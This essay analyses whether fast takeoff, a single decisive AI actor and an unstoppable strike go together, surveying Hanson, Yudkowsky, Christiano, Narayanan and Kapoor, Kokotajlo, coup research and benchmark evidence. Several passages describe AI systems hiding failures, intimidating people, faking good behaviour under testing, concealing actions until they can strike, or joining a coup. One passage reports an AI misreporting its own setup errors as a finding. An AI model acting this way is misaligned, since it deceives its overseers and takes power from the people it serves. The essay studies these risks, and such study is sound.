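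Thomson's arithmetic also applies to opinions about AI. Suppose a person's confidence in foom, in a single decisive actor and in an unstoppable strike each depended on two premises, and each pair of beliefs shared one premise, like the tasks in the table. The three beliefs would correlate at 0.5 across people even though no single view underlay all three. Holding any one premise fixed would remove only part of the correlation, whereas holding a common cause fixed would remove all of it.

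### From many modules to no takeover

Foom would require one project to improve much faster than everyone else. Let P be the project's capacity to innovate and W the rest of the world's, and let them grow at rates p and w. Then

$$\frac{P(t)}{W(t)} = \frac{P(0)}{W(0)}\,e^{(p-w)\,t}$$

A project that starts with a millionth of the world's capacity and catches up within three weeks has to double its capacity relative to the world about twenty times, or roughly once a day. Hanson puts the doubling time of the world economy at fifteen years, so the project would have to grow more than 5,000 times as fast.

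Self-improvement does not necessarily give the project that advantage. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but if it helps programmers everywhere about equally, p and w rise together and the project still has a millionth of the world's capacity. Hanson points out that Bostrom draws humanity's abilities as a flat line that the AI crosses. That assumes the project shares nothing and that everyone else's tools barely improve in the meantime.

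The compact side replies that the feedback need not be equal. A team that has found the missing principle can improve in a way that nobody else can, just as hominids improved in ways that chimpanzees could not copy. Hanson, by contrast, thinks human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that the difference mattered because it let people pass innovations on to one another. Both sides can claim this history as support, since a small change in the brain did eventually lead to enormous power, but that power came through large numbers of people sharing what they knew over many thousands of years.

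Hanson argues that making thousands of modules much better would take far more innovation than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could manage. The number of modules alone does not establish this, because the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, which would be dozens for every module. His argument also depends on his other premise, that the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to improve the same things, which leaves few easy gains for a single project to make alone.

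If innovation is piecemeal, a single decisive actor is also unlikely because teams that improve a module usually sell access to it, which pays for their next project and lets others build on their work. A project that kept everything secret would give up that income and still have to improve all its other modules alone. Hanson adds that most progress in software seems to follow progress in hardware, because good ideas can't be used until computers are cheap enough to run them. Lower hardware prices also help a project's competitors.

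Byrnes's project would not need the income, since he expects it to run on a handful of chips. He also believes existing hardware is already more than enough. If so, a missing idea is holding AI back, and whoever finds it first has a real advantage. Hanson himself makes an exception for brain emulations, machines that run copies of particular human brains. An emulation that almost works is not much use, so success could bring a sudden gain.

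The many-parts view does less to rule out an unstoppable strike. Hanson treats theft as another set of mental tasks, so the team's AI would have to become better at theft than an entire economy, including other AIs, is at protecting itself. This is a good reason to doubt that a small project could overpower everyone, but it depends on the attacker having no great lead. It also does not apply to attacks that work without such a lead, such as an engineered pandemic.

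### Power through deployment

Hanson doubts that anyone could quickly build a vastly superior mind. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on a later step, from what an AI can do to what it changes in the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "normal" to mean that people can and should remain in control of AI as a tool, and that its effects on the economy will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can still have large effects.

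Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as language models, and *innovation* turns these into products. People then have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and that a better model removes only some of these limits. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They also report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day.

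In medicine, the time needed for patient trials limits how much a more intelligent AI could speed up drug development. Suppose a new drug takes three years to discover and eight years to test in patients. An AI that made discovery instant would shorten the process from eleven years to eight, or by 27%, however intelligent it was. Shortening it further would require changing how trials work.

Someone who expects a takeover can accept all of this and reply that a hostile AI would not seek regulatory approval, such as a drug licence. The superintelligence Byrnes describes makes money, hacks chips and manipulates people, none of which requires organisations to adopt it first. Kapoor said in a 2025 podcast for the Carnegie Endowment that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices to wield power. But people can be manipulated into such choices, or make them without knowing what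 they are allowing the AI to do.

Much therefore depends on how far an AI could surpass people at manipulation and strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human forecasters with simple tools already come close to the *irreducible error*, the part of an outcome that nobody could predict from the available information. For example, nobody can predict a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time on average. In chess, by contrast, extra computation continues to produce better moves.

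The writer Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution on the savannah did not select people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think human brains are anywhere near the best possible at it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they were comparing AI with people who have training, data and tools, including AI, rather than with unaided brains, and that human ability improves as those resources improve. This defends their comparison, but an AI that relies as little as possible on slower human judgement might still act well before a human team with the same tools could respond.

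They therefore argue against the three beliefs separately. They reject fast takeoff because they think the main limits lie outside the AI. Kapoor and Narayanan addressed concentration in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, writing that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced capabilities within months because the core techniques are widely known. They rely on control and *resilience* to protect against a strike, where resilience means defences spread across society rather than a single barrier around the technology. They accept that an attacker can skip the slow process of adoption, so their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

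### What they accept about capability

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving, and their recent writing makes this more explicit. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. They say they take *recursive self-improvement* (AI automating AI research) seriously. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will.

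They accept that AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, and see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. In their own first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. But about a month earlier, Narayanan had written that AI might overcome such limits in creativity and judgement in the near future, so he left them out of his argument. He also accepted that AI now writes close to 100% of the code at many companies. That is hard to reconcile with Hanson's expectation in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", although Hanson's argument against one project outpacing the rest of the world does not depend on the date.

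Narayanan expects no sudden change even when AI can do every task that can be specified in most office jobs. People would still do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise, so they would remain a bottleneck. He thinks this is good because it keeps people in control. Byrnes could agree about present models and still draw the opposite conclusion about the future. On the compact view, general intelligence is for working out what needs doing when nobody has specified it, so an AI that had it would also do the work between tasks.

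The largest concession concerns self-improvement. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor maintained that the limits they proposed would hold even if AI improved itself, but admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described the framework as correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 he wrote that human control could break down in a fully closed loop of AI building AI, and that regulating this loop would be better than limiting computing power. He still doubted that the loop would lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks are external.

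This leaves less disagreement about foom than the debate might suggest. Narayanan's argument no longer requires AI research to be beyond AI's ability, only that something outside the laboratory slow the results down. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is closer to Hanson's position. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he expects models to become superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, which would make experiments much easier, but he doubts that this would make the models dramatically different in kind.

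### How tightly the rejections hang together

Hanson mainly denies that a few principles are enough for intelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly deny that intelligence by itself gives great power. They share the broader idea that ability is spread across many modules, tools or institutions, and that no single project controls enough of them. Someone who holds that idea would naturally doubt all three beliefs, although Hanson could be wrong about brains even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about institutions.

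Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own position and that of *AI 2027* as rival worldviews. In each, assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence reinforce one another in a "tight bundle". They warn that people who mix the two worldviews risk contradicting themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong about nearly everything. A forecaster who shares their worldview would tend to reject the three beliefs together, and an error in that worldview would affect all three answers.

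But the same guide separates their economic argument from their safety argument. The economic argument is that better AI will not remove the barriers to adoption, and the safety argument is that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor say the two overlap so little that a person can coherently accept only one. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its dangers in areas such as cyberattacks and biology are unusual enough to justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor say many other readers have found the framework useful on economics and unconvincing on safety.

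## Positions that hold one of the beliefs without the others

Hanson doubts that any one AI will race ahead of the world, but he expects the world as a whole to speed up enormously. His *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) estimates that hunter-gatherer populations doubled about every 250,000 years and farming populations every 900, and that the industrial economy doubles about every fifteen. If another change of this kind makes growth 60 to 250 times faster, as farming and industry did, he expects the economy to double in between a week and a month, though dividing fifteen years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. His *AI Risk Again* (2023) puts the doubling time at a few months or less, after a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries.

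Two past transitions are weak evidence for a forecast, and Hanson claims only that it would be foolish to ignore them. He also proposes a mechanism, brain emulations or "ems", which engineers could build from detailed brain scans without understanding intelligence. Ems would be about as good as people at most jobs, so once they cost slightly less than human wages, they could take over a huge number of jobs almost at once. Companies could then copy a trained worker instead of waiting for one to grow up, and the price of a worker would fall as fast as the price of computing. Hanson says his forecast doesn't depend on how quickly machines become more intelligent.

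Hanson's argument therefore doesn't need the compact view. It relies on cheap copying, where Yudkowsky's relies on a few powerful principles. Hanson also doesn't predict a single winner. In *The Age of Em*, which Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reviews, up to a thousand scanned people produce vast clans of copies that compete with each other. Hanson thinks war between ems and humans is possible but unlikely if the two are well integrated, just as short people don't conspire to murder tall ones.

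Strictly, foom is an AI system's rise to far beyond human ability. Hanson's scenario of explosive economic growth with ems (emulated human brains) doesn't require that, because an em could stay at human level while the economy around it exploded. On this reading, Hanson rejects all three beliefs, so his position, the best-known mixed one, isn't actually mixed. Yudkowsky's phrase "collective FOOM" suggests a looser reading, under which Hanson accepts foom without the other two beliefs.

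Another participant in the 2008 debate thought that ems could still produce a single winner. Let s be the research done so far on emulation, in researcher-years, h the project's hardware, and e(s) the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s)$$

If a project with 5,000 human researchers gets enough hardware for five million emulated ones (ems), it can do a thousand times as much research each year, and any improvement in e makes it faster still. A government could provide the hardware by handing over much of its country's server capacity. Hanson replied that the project would have profits to invest, but so would everyone else with money, and that using an em in-house costs the firm whatever it could have earned by renting it out. His critic answered that while only one project knows how to make cheap ems, it gets far more research per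 dollar than anyone else. They disagreed mainly about whether the leading project would keep the method to itself.

### Slow takeoff by Christiano's test

Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning, which makes Hanson's route look less likely. In Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Paul Christiano is the new holder of the "gradualist torch", and his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" is the main statement of the position. Christiano argues, without relying on ems, that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the economy and the military balance.

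He also proposed a test, which AI Impacts used to look for historical precedents. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with a little under 5% for an economy that doubles every fifteen. So even a slow takeoff, in this sense, could transform the world within a few years.

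Christiano drops the idea that one missing principle separates modest AI from powerful AI. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could have 95% of a later system's technology but far less than 95% of its effect. An AI that can hide nearly all of its actions from its operators still has a reason to wait until it can hide all of them, and then to act. Yudkowsky expects the economy to grow at its usual rate until everyone is dead.

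As this reply suggests, the test measures AI's effect on the economy, and capability might follow a different path. If laws kept AI out of most industries for a decade while it steadily improved, and those laws were then lifted all at once, the takeoff would look fast by this test. The test also gives an odd result for Hanson, who expects a transition shared across the economy. In one of his 2008 paths, the economy begins to double annually within three years of the first noticeable change. If the growth rate climbs by a steady percentage over those years, output rises by only about 80% in the four years before annual doubling begins. That is short of a doubling, so the transition would narrowly count as fast.

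Alexander reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Recording his answer as "no" omits that probability, which might be the part of his forecast that matters most to someone deciding how to prepare.

### A decisive lead without foom

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in what he called a soft takeoff, meaning something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a great power thirty years ahead of its rivals during the industrial era could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between four months and three years, and leads of that length are common in technology.

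The leader would have to keep its ideas secret for that long. Kokotajlo thought it could, because spying and leaks depend on people and institutions that wouldn't speed up nearly as much as the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a project would reach a decisive advantage in a soft takeoff.

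Unlike the team in the classic scenario, Kokotajlo's leader doesn't need a great insight. A large enough pile of ordinary ideas would do.

He later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explains in Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time:

$$\text{lead in years} = \frac{\text{ideas that only the leader has}}{\text{ideas the rival gains per year}}$$

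Suppose public discoveries supply everyone with 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, so it is three years ahead. If public progress becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 secrets give the leader a lead of less than four months. Even if the leader added 100 secrets a year for three years, doubling its total, its lead would be only about seven months. If progress is ten times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, that is equivalent to a lead of about six years then, and Kokotajlo's argument needs thirty.

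If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the problem disappears. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The earlier calculation of lead times made the same assumption, with a project staying six months ahead throughout the takeoff. But if nine-tenths of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

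Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely progress is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive lead. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research might be enough for a single company to gain one at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He reported that Christiano considered a decisive advantage plausible for a major country but not for a company. Kokotajlo replied that he had imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting the United States. He thought AIs would probably have taken over the company first.

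A small group could also use AI systems that remained under its control to seize a government. Tom Davidson discusses this danger in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview about a paper he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar at Forethought, a research institute. People who attempt a coup normally need soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least not to resist. If AI systems did those jobs, the plotters would need far fewer people. A head of state could order systems personally loyal to him, or a developer could hide a secret loyalty in software that the army later buys. A few people at a company might also have exclusive access to its best systems for hacking and strategy.

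None of this requires foom, or an AI much more intelligent than a human, because the plotters start inside institutions that already have armies and money. The paper's scenario also relies on AIs that do what they are told, whereas the classic scenario relies on one that doesn't. A group that took over one country would not be a single decisive actor, because it would not control the rest of the world, though it might become one if that country had the best AI.

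Human and AI takeovers may be hard to separate in practice. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power and can't easily use other humans to keep it in check. They might therefore make it easy for an AI with its own goals to take over instead.

### Fast takeoff when improvement is hard

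All three beliefs are true in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and several others published in 2025. The scenario reaches that ending without assuming that AI is easy to improve. In its forecast, human researchers alone would need much longer to complete each stage beyond human-level research than the one before. But AI systems take over the research, and their effort grows even faster than the difficulty.

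The following figures are made up to show how this works.

| Stage | Time human researchers would need | Speed-up from AI researchers | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| From human-level to superhuman coding and research | 5 years | 10 times | 6 months |
| To research far beyond the best humans | 25 years | 100 times | 3 months |
| To superintelligence in every field | 125 years | 1,000 times | 6 to 7 weeks |

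Each stage is five times as hard as the one before, yet all the stages together take less than eleven months. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rises steeply, but optimisation power rises more steeply. If the speed-up only tripled from stage to stage, to 10, 30 and 90 times, the stages would take about two years and nine months in total, and each would take longer than the last.

Someone who holds the many-parts view could accept the second column of this table but dispute the third, because even a million tireless researchers need computers to run their experiments. If waiting for experiments limited the total speed-up to a factor of 20, the last stage alone would take more than six years.

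Davidson used a related approach in an earlier report for Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He then estimated how much more "effective compute" the second kind of AI would need than the first. Effective compute combines computing power with the quality of algorithms. With this approach, takeoff can also be short or long without anyone discovering a core of intelligence.

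Someone can therefore believe that intelligence takes an enormous amount of work and still expect foom. Byrnes also expects foom, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks little work will remain, and his argument doesn't rely on self-improvement. People who agree that takeover will be fast may disagree completely about what intelligence is.

### Losing control with no single winner

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes two ways humanity could lose control of its future to AI. He thinks they are more realistic than the usual picture of one powerful, malicious system that takes its creators by surprise.

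One of these positions expects people to lose control to AI slowly. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing the number of reported crimes. It works much less well for what they care about, such as reducing the number of actual crimes. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints, which at first would mean solving the problems people complain about. As the AI improved, it would also reduce complaints by hiding failures and intimidating people. Officials would notice some of this and change the targets, but eventually the system would be too complicated for them to correct without more AI, which would have measurable targets of its own. A country that stopped using AI this way would fall behind the others. Many people would be getting richer throughout, and they might never agree that anything had gone wrong.

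There is no strike and no winner in this story, but humans still permanently lose their influence over the future. Christiano would have to answer "no" to all three beliefs in that world, as LeCun does. So the bottom row of the table of eight combinations, where defences hold, has to include people who expect a catastrophe without an attack.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they couldn't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in those roles, the incentive to serve people weakens, even if every AI does what its owner wants. When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in others. For example, a government that gets its revenue from automated companies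 has less reason to listen to voters, who then have less power to regulate those companies. This argument doesn't require the compact view, because AI only has to become a cheaper or better substitute for people across most of society, which could happen one skill at a time.

Christiano's other story ends suddenly. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. An AI that wants influence has good reason to score well, because that gets people to use it, so its behaviour may look like that of an AI with the intended goals. Testing for good behaviour may only teach it to appear well behaved. Such systems might spend years running companies and giving sensible advice, until so much depends on them that humans couldn't recover if many failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off the first few failures, which cause others. Christiano also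 describes a version without violence, in which military leaders give an order that nobody carries out.

This scenario involves an unstoppable strike without foom and, at least at the start, many actors. It also assumes that people will have handed over most of society to AIs before they notice the danger, a premise the compact view doesn't supply. Kokotajlo wrote in his review that he had come to see one version as the most plausible disaster, with AIs joining a new coalition and launching a coup against the humans in charge. AIs that coordinate that well would be hard to classify as many actors or one.

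Christiano thinks the speed of takeoff affects how many actors there are. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects few AIs to be in use before the dangerous ones arrive, and events to look more like the classic scenario, with the same problems inside a single laboratory. Someone who accepted his whole account could therefore move from the "many actors" rows to the "single actor" rows just by changing their mind about speed.

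### Stopping a fast leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take seriously the possibility that one AI project could quickly pull ahead, but think that rivals could stop it. They expect states to sabotage any project that seems about to give one country control over the rest. A state could begin with cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if those failed, attack the data centres. Because each government knows that the others can do this, it has a reason not to try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

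Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, summarises why a state might feel it had to act. A rival might use AI to gain drone swarms or cyberweapons that nobody else could counter, and if AI does most work, the number of AI systems a country can run may matter as much as the size of its workforce does now. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore still hold that intelligence gives great power, without which sabotage would make little sense.

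They have to give up the idea that a small team could do it alone. Data centres are easy to see and attack because they are large and use a great deal of electricity. If Byrnes is right that about ten chips would be enough, no foreign government could be sure of finding the chips.

Sabotage also has to come early. If a state needs six months to discover what a rival is doing, agree on a response and carry it out, it can interrupt a takeoff that lasts two years but not one that lasts two months. The leader may also be able to protect its computers once it has a superintelligence. So the strategy shows that a strike might be preventable before the leader has its advantage, but gives much less reason to think that anyone could stop one afterwards.

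Kokotajlo has since worked on ways for governments to slow AI down by agreement. He and many co-authors wrote "AI 2040", a policy roadmap that he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. The roadmap has the United States and China being extremely open with each other about AI research, so that neither feels it has to race. Someone can expect a fast takeover if nobody intervenes and also think that governments could prevent it. Whether such a person believes in an unstoppable strike depends on whether the question is about what happens without intervention or about what governments could prevent.

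### Where the positions fall

With these positions filled in, the eight combinations look like this.

| Foom | Single decisive actor | Unstoppable strike | Position | What replaces or adds to the compact view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yudkowsky and Byrnes; also *AI 2027*, in one ending | In *AI 2027*, research effort grows faster than difficulty |
| Yes | Yes | No | *Superintelligence Strategy*, if rivals act early | Large, visible data centres that rivals can sabotage |
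| Yes | No | Yes | Yudkowsky's fallback, in which AIs trade improvements and leave humans behind | AIs copy each other's advances |
| Yes | No | No | Hanson's em economy, if rapid economic growth counts as foom | Cheap copies of human minds, which many firms can buy |
| No | Yes | Yes | Kokotajlo's 2019 argument; AI-enabled coups, if the group goes on to dominate the world | Secrecy, or control of existing institutions |
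| No | Yes | No | *Superintelligence Strategy*, applied to a slower leader | The same sabotage, with more time to carry it out |
| No | No | Yes | The sudden failure in *What failure looks like* | People depend on AI too much to recover |
| No | No | No | LeCun; Narayanan and Kapoor; Hanson, on the strict definition of foom; also the slow failure in *What failure looks like* and *Gradual Disempowerment* | Limits on AI's speed and power, or a loss of control that involves no attack |

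Each row contains a coherent argument, so none of the three beliefs logically requires the others. The table shows very little about how many people hold each position. It is also a poor guide to what the people named in it believe, because Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky, for example, both argued from premises they doubted. Kokotajlo thought a fast takeoff more likely, but wrote about a soft one to show that a decisive lead was possible either way. Yudkowsky appears twice because he argued that humans would lose even if he was wrong to expect a single winner.

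Mixed positions are also weak evidence against a common cause. In the earlier example of a group split evenly over the compact view, that view fully explains the correlation, yet 37.5% of the group falls in the six mixed rows. If the same beliefs were unrelated, about three-quarters would. A survey that found many people with mixed views could be consistent with either a common cause or unrelated beliefs, depending on how many it found.

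*AI 2027* is a bigger problem for the compact-view explanation than any of the mixed positions. Its readers can come to hold all three beliefs because they expect AI to speed up progress by automating research, and then infer from that speed that there will be a single winner and an unstoppable strike. If many people have reasoned this way, the three beliefs will still be correlated among people who all think intelligence is complicated.

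## Evidence on whether general intelligence is compact and quickly improvable

The human and chimpanzee lines split a few million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and only the human line built cities. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a modest change to an ape's brain can bring an enormous gain in ability, and that AI could make a similar gain.

His argument assumes that evolution had been favouring intelligence all along, in which case a jump after so long would suggest that intelligence tends to improve in jumps. Christiano rejects that assumption. Evolution favours animals that leave more surviving young, and for most of history being good at passing on knowledge did little to help with that. On Christiano's account, chimpanzees are bad at culture because there was almost no selection for it, so easy gains were still available when evolution began to favour it. AI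 developers want useful systems from the start, so they should make each easy improvement as it becomes possible, and progress should be smoother.

One defender of this reply imagined a student who takes up abstract algebra after years of physics. The student's algebra would improve suddenly, but only because their earlier effort had gone into physics.

An AI researcher who examined Christiano's reply in 2020 thought it depended on two claims. The first, which the researcher gave a 50% chance, was that fairly simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at culture. The second, which the researcher gave a 30% chance, was that people will keep finding every simple change that would make AI much more useful. People can overlook simple ideas, as when the field of AI neglected neural networks for years after an influential book criticised them. A commenter pointed out that if the reply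 needs both claims, and they are independent, it has only a 15% chance of being right. But the researcher moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, because these might not be the right two questions to ask.

The same researcher gave 45% to Christiano's kind of explanation for why other animals lack advanced culture, and 55% to two explanations under which gains could come abruptly anyway. The likelier of those two, at 40%, is that culture isn't worth much until animals can copy each other accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill survives on average for

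$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

generations of learners, counting the first one to hold it. That is 10 when p is 0.9, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more useful. However, some skills are much easier to copy than others. Catching a fish might pass the threshold long before building a house does, so the total stock of culture could still grow gradually.

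Sarah Constantin's essay *Is Human Intelligence Simple?*, excerpted on the blog Roughly Daily, distinguishes the problem-solving abilities humans share with other animals from the abilities only humans have. Some other mammals and some birds use tools, and many vertebrates can learn to solve a puzzle for food. Constantin sees no sign that this general problem-solving arose surprisingly fast, given how long animals have existed. The uniquely human abilities did appear surprisingly recently, and she thinks it reasonable to favour the hypothesis that they share a physical cause.

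The comparison with chimpanzees supports part of the compact view. A small addition to an ape's brain made a great difference, but the ape's brain was already the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and an engineer has to build that part as well. Byrnes's argument from the genome is better evidence that the whole recipe is short.

Evolution is a poorer guide to power, because humans gained their power by sharing knowledge over thousands of generations. An AI might do the same much faster, or copy what humans already know, but the human case doesn't directly show how much power one very intelligent system would have by itself.

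### One score for many tasks

If general intelligence is one ability, AI systems that do well on one kind of task should do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores for three leading models.

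| Model | Developer | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 162 | Below 170 | Not given |

The best overall model set a record in mathematics but ranked below Fable 5.1 in software engineering. All three models are close overall, and their ranking varies by subject.

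A single index can summarise AI benchmark scores well even if there is no single ability behind them. Thomson's sampling model showed how this could happen with human test scores. It could also happen with AI because newer models usually have more computing power, more data and better training than older ones, so they improve at almost everything together. Suppose a model's score in each of two subjects is the sum of a shared trend with a variance of 9 and an independent part with a variance of 1. The two scores then correlate at 0.9 across all models, but not at all among models at the same point on the trend. A strong common factor in benchmark scores might therefore measure how much developers spent and when they spent it.

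The index is also a poor guide to some kinds of work. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In October, the top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that require judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

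The next round, in November, is harder to reconcile with a single ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tie on the ECI. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

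OpenAI found similar differences within its own research. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, measures the uneven performance of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. Udinmwen (2026) summarises the results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

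Defenders of the compact view can reply that uneven ability may come from uneven practice. Developers train models partly through *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. This is easiest when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how such training drove progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. The same learning method could therefore produce both the strengths and the weaknesses.

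That is a fair defence of compactness, but it weakens the argument for foom. If general ability were a single quantity, an AI that became superhuman at programming would soon become superhuman at strategy and persuasion too. But if each ability depends on separate practice, those with the slowest feedback could lag for years. Present models show that one general method can cover a very wide range of work, but not that improving one skill improves all the others at a similar rate.

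The tests of real work also give some evidence about how AI might gain power. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI has had less economic effect than its benchmark scores would imply because work that meets 65% of the requirements still fails, and a person has to find and fix the mistakes. When a model reaches the standard, people hand over the whole task. Epoch AI has already partly automated one simple kind of chart this way and removed it from the test. So AI's influence could grow quite suddenly in one task after another even if its ability grows steadily. Yudkowsky told Christiano something similar about an AI with 95% of the technology and far less than 95% of the effect. But nobody has tested the much stronger claim that a superintelligence could overpower the world, and success at office work isn't much evidence for it.

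### The predictions of 2008

Some of the many predictions Hanson and Yudkowsky made in their debate can now be checked. In 2023 a reader searched the nearly 700-page published version for predictions on which they differed. Cyc, in the first row of the table, is a database of facts about the world that people enter by hand.

| Question | Yudkowsky's answer | Hanson's answer | The reader's verdict |
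|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will other AI come before brain emulations? | Probably | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become more alike | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one system help others? | Seldom | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than hardware? | Yes | No | Hanson |
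| Does AI need a great store of human knowledge? | Not with the right design | Yes | Unclear |
| Are a few insights enough? | About ten, or perhaps one or two | No, it takes thousands of small ones | Depends on the interpretation |

The reader concluded that Hanson had done slightly better. The row on hardware probably matters most for the compact view. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. Instead, the computing power used for leading machine-learning systems doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, an increase of about 65,000 times over sixteen doublings.

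Other readers disputed the verdicts. One would have given the row on sharing to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch instead of reusing what an older one learned. Two neural networks can be merged by averaging their *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, but this generally works only if the networks shared the early part of their training. Developers do often train one language model on text that another has written, which passes on a good deal of knowledge without copying the other model's weights.

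A more serious complaint was that the score left out the biggest surprise. Hanson admired Cyc because he thought people would need to enter a lot of knowledge into an AI before it could learn well on its own. On that view, a simple network with an enormous amount of hardware shouldn't have been able to write essays, translate and program. Yudkowsky has since claimed that the success of such networks supports his side. The reader who compiled the score searched the debate for a clear prediction that simple designs would generalise so widely, and didn't find one.

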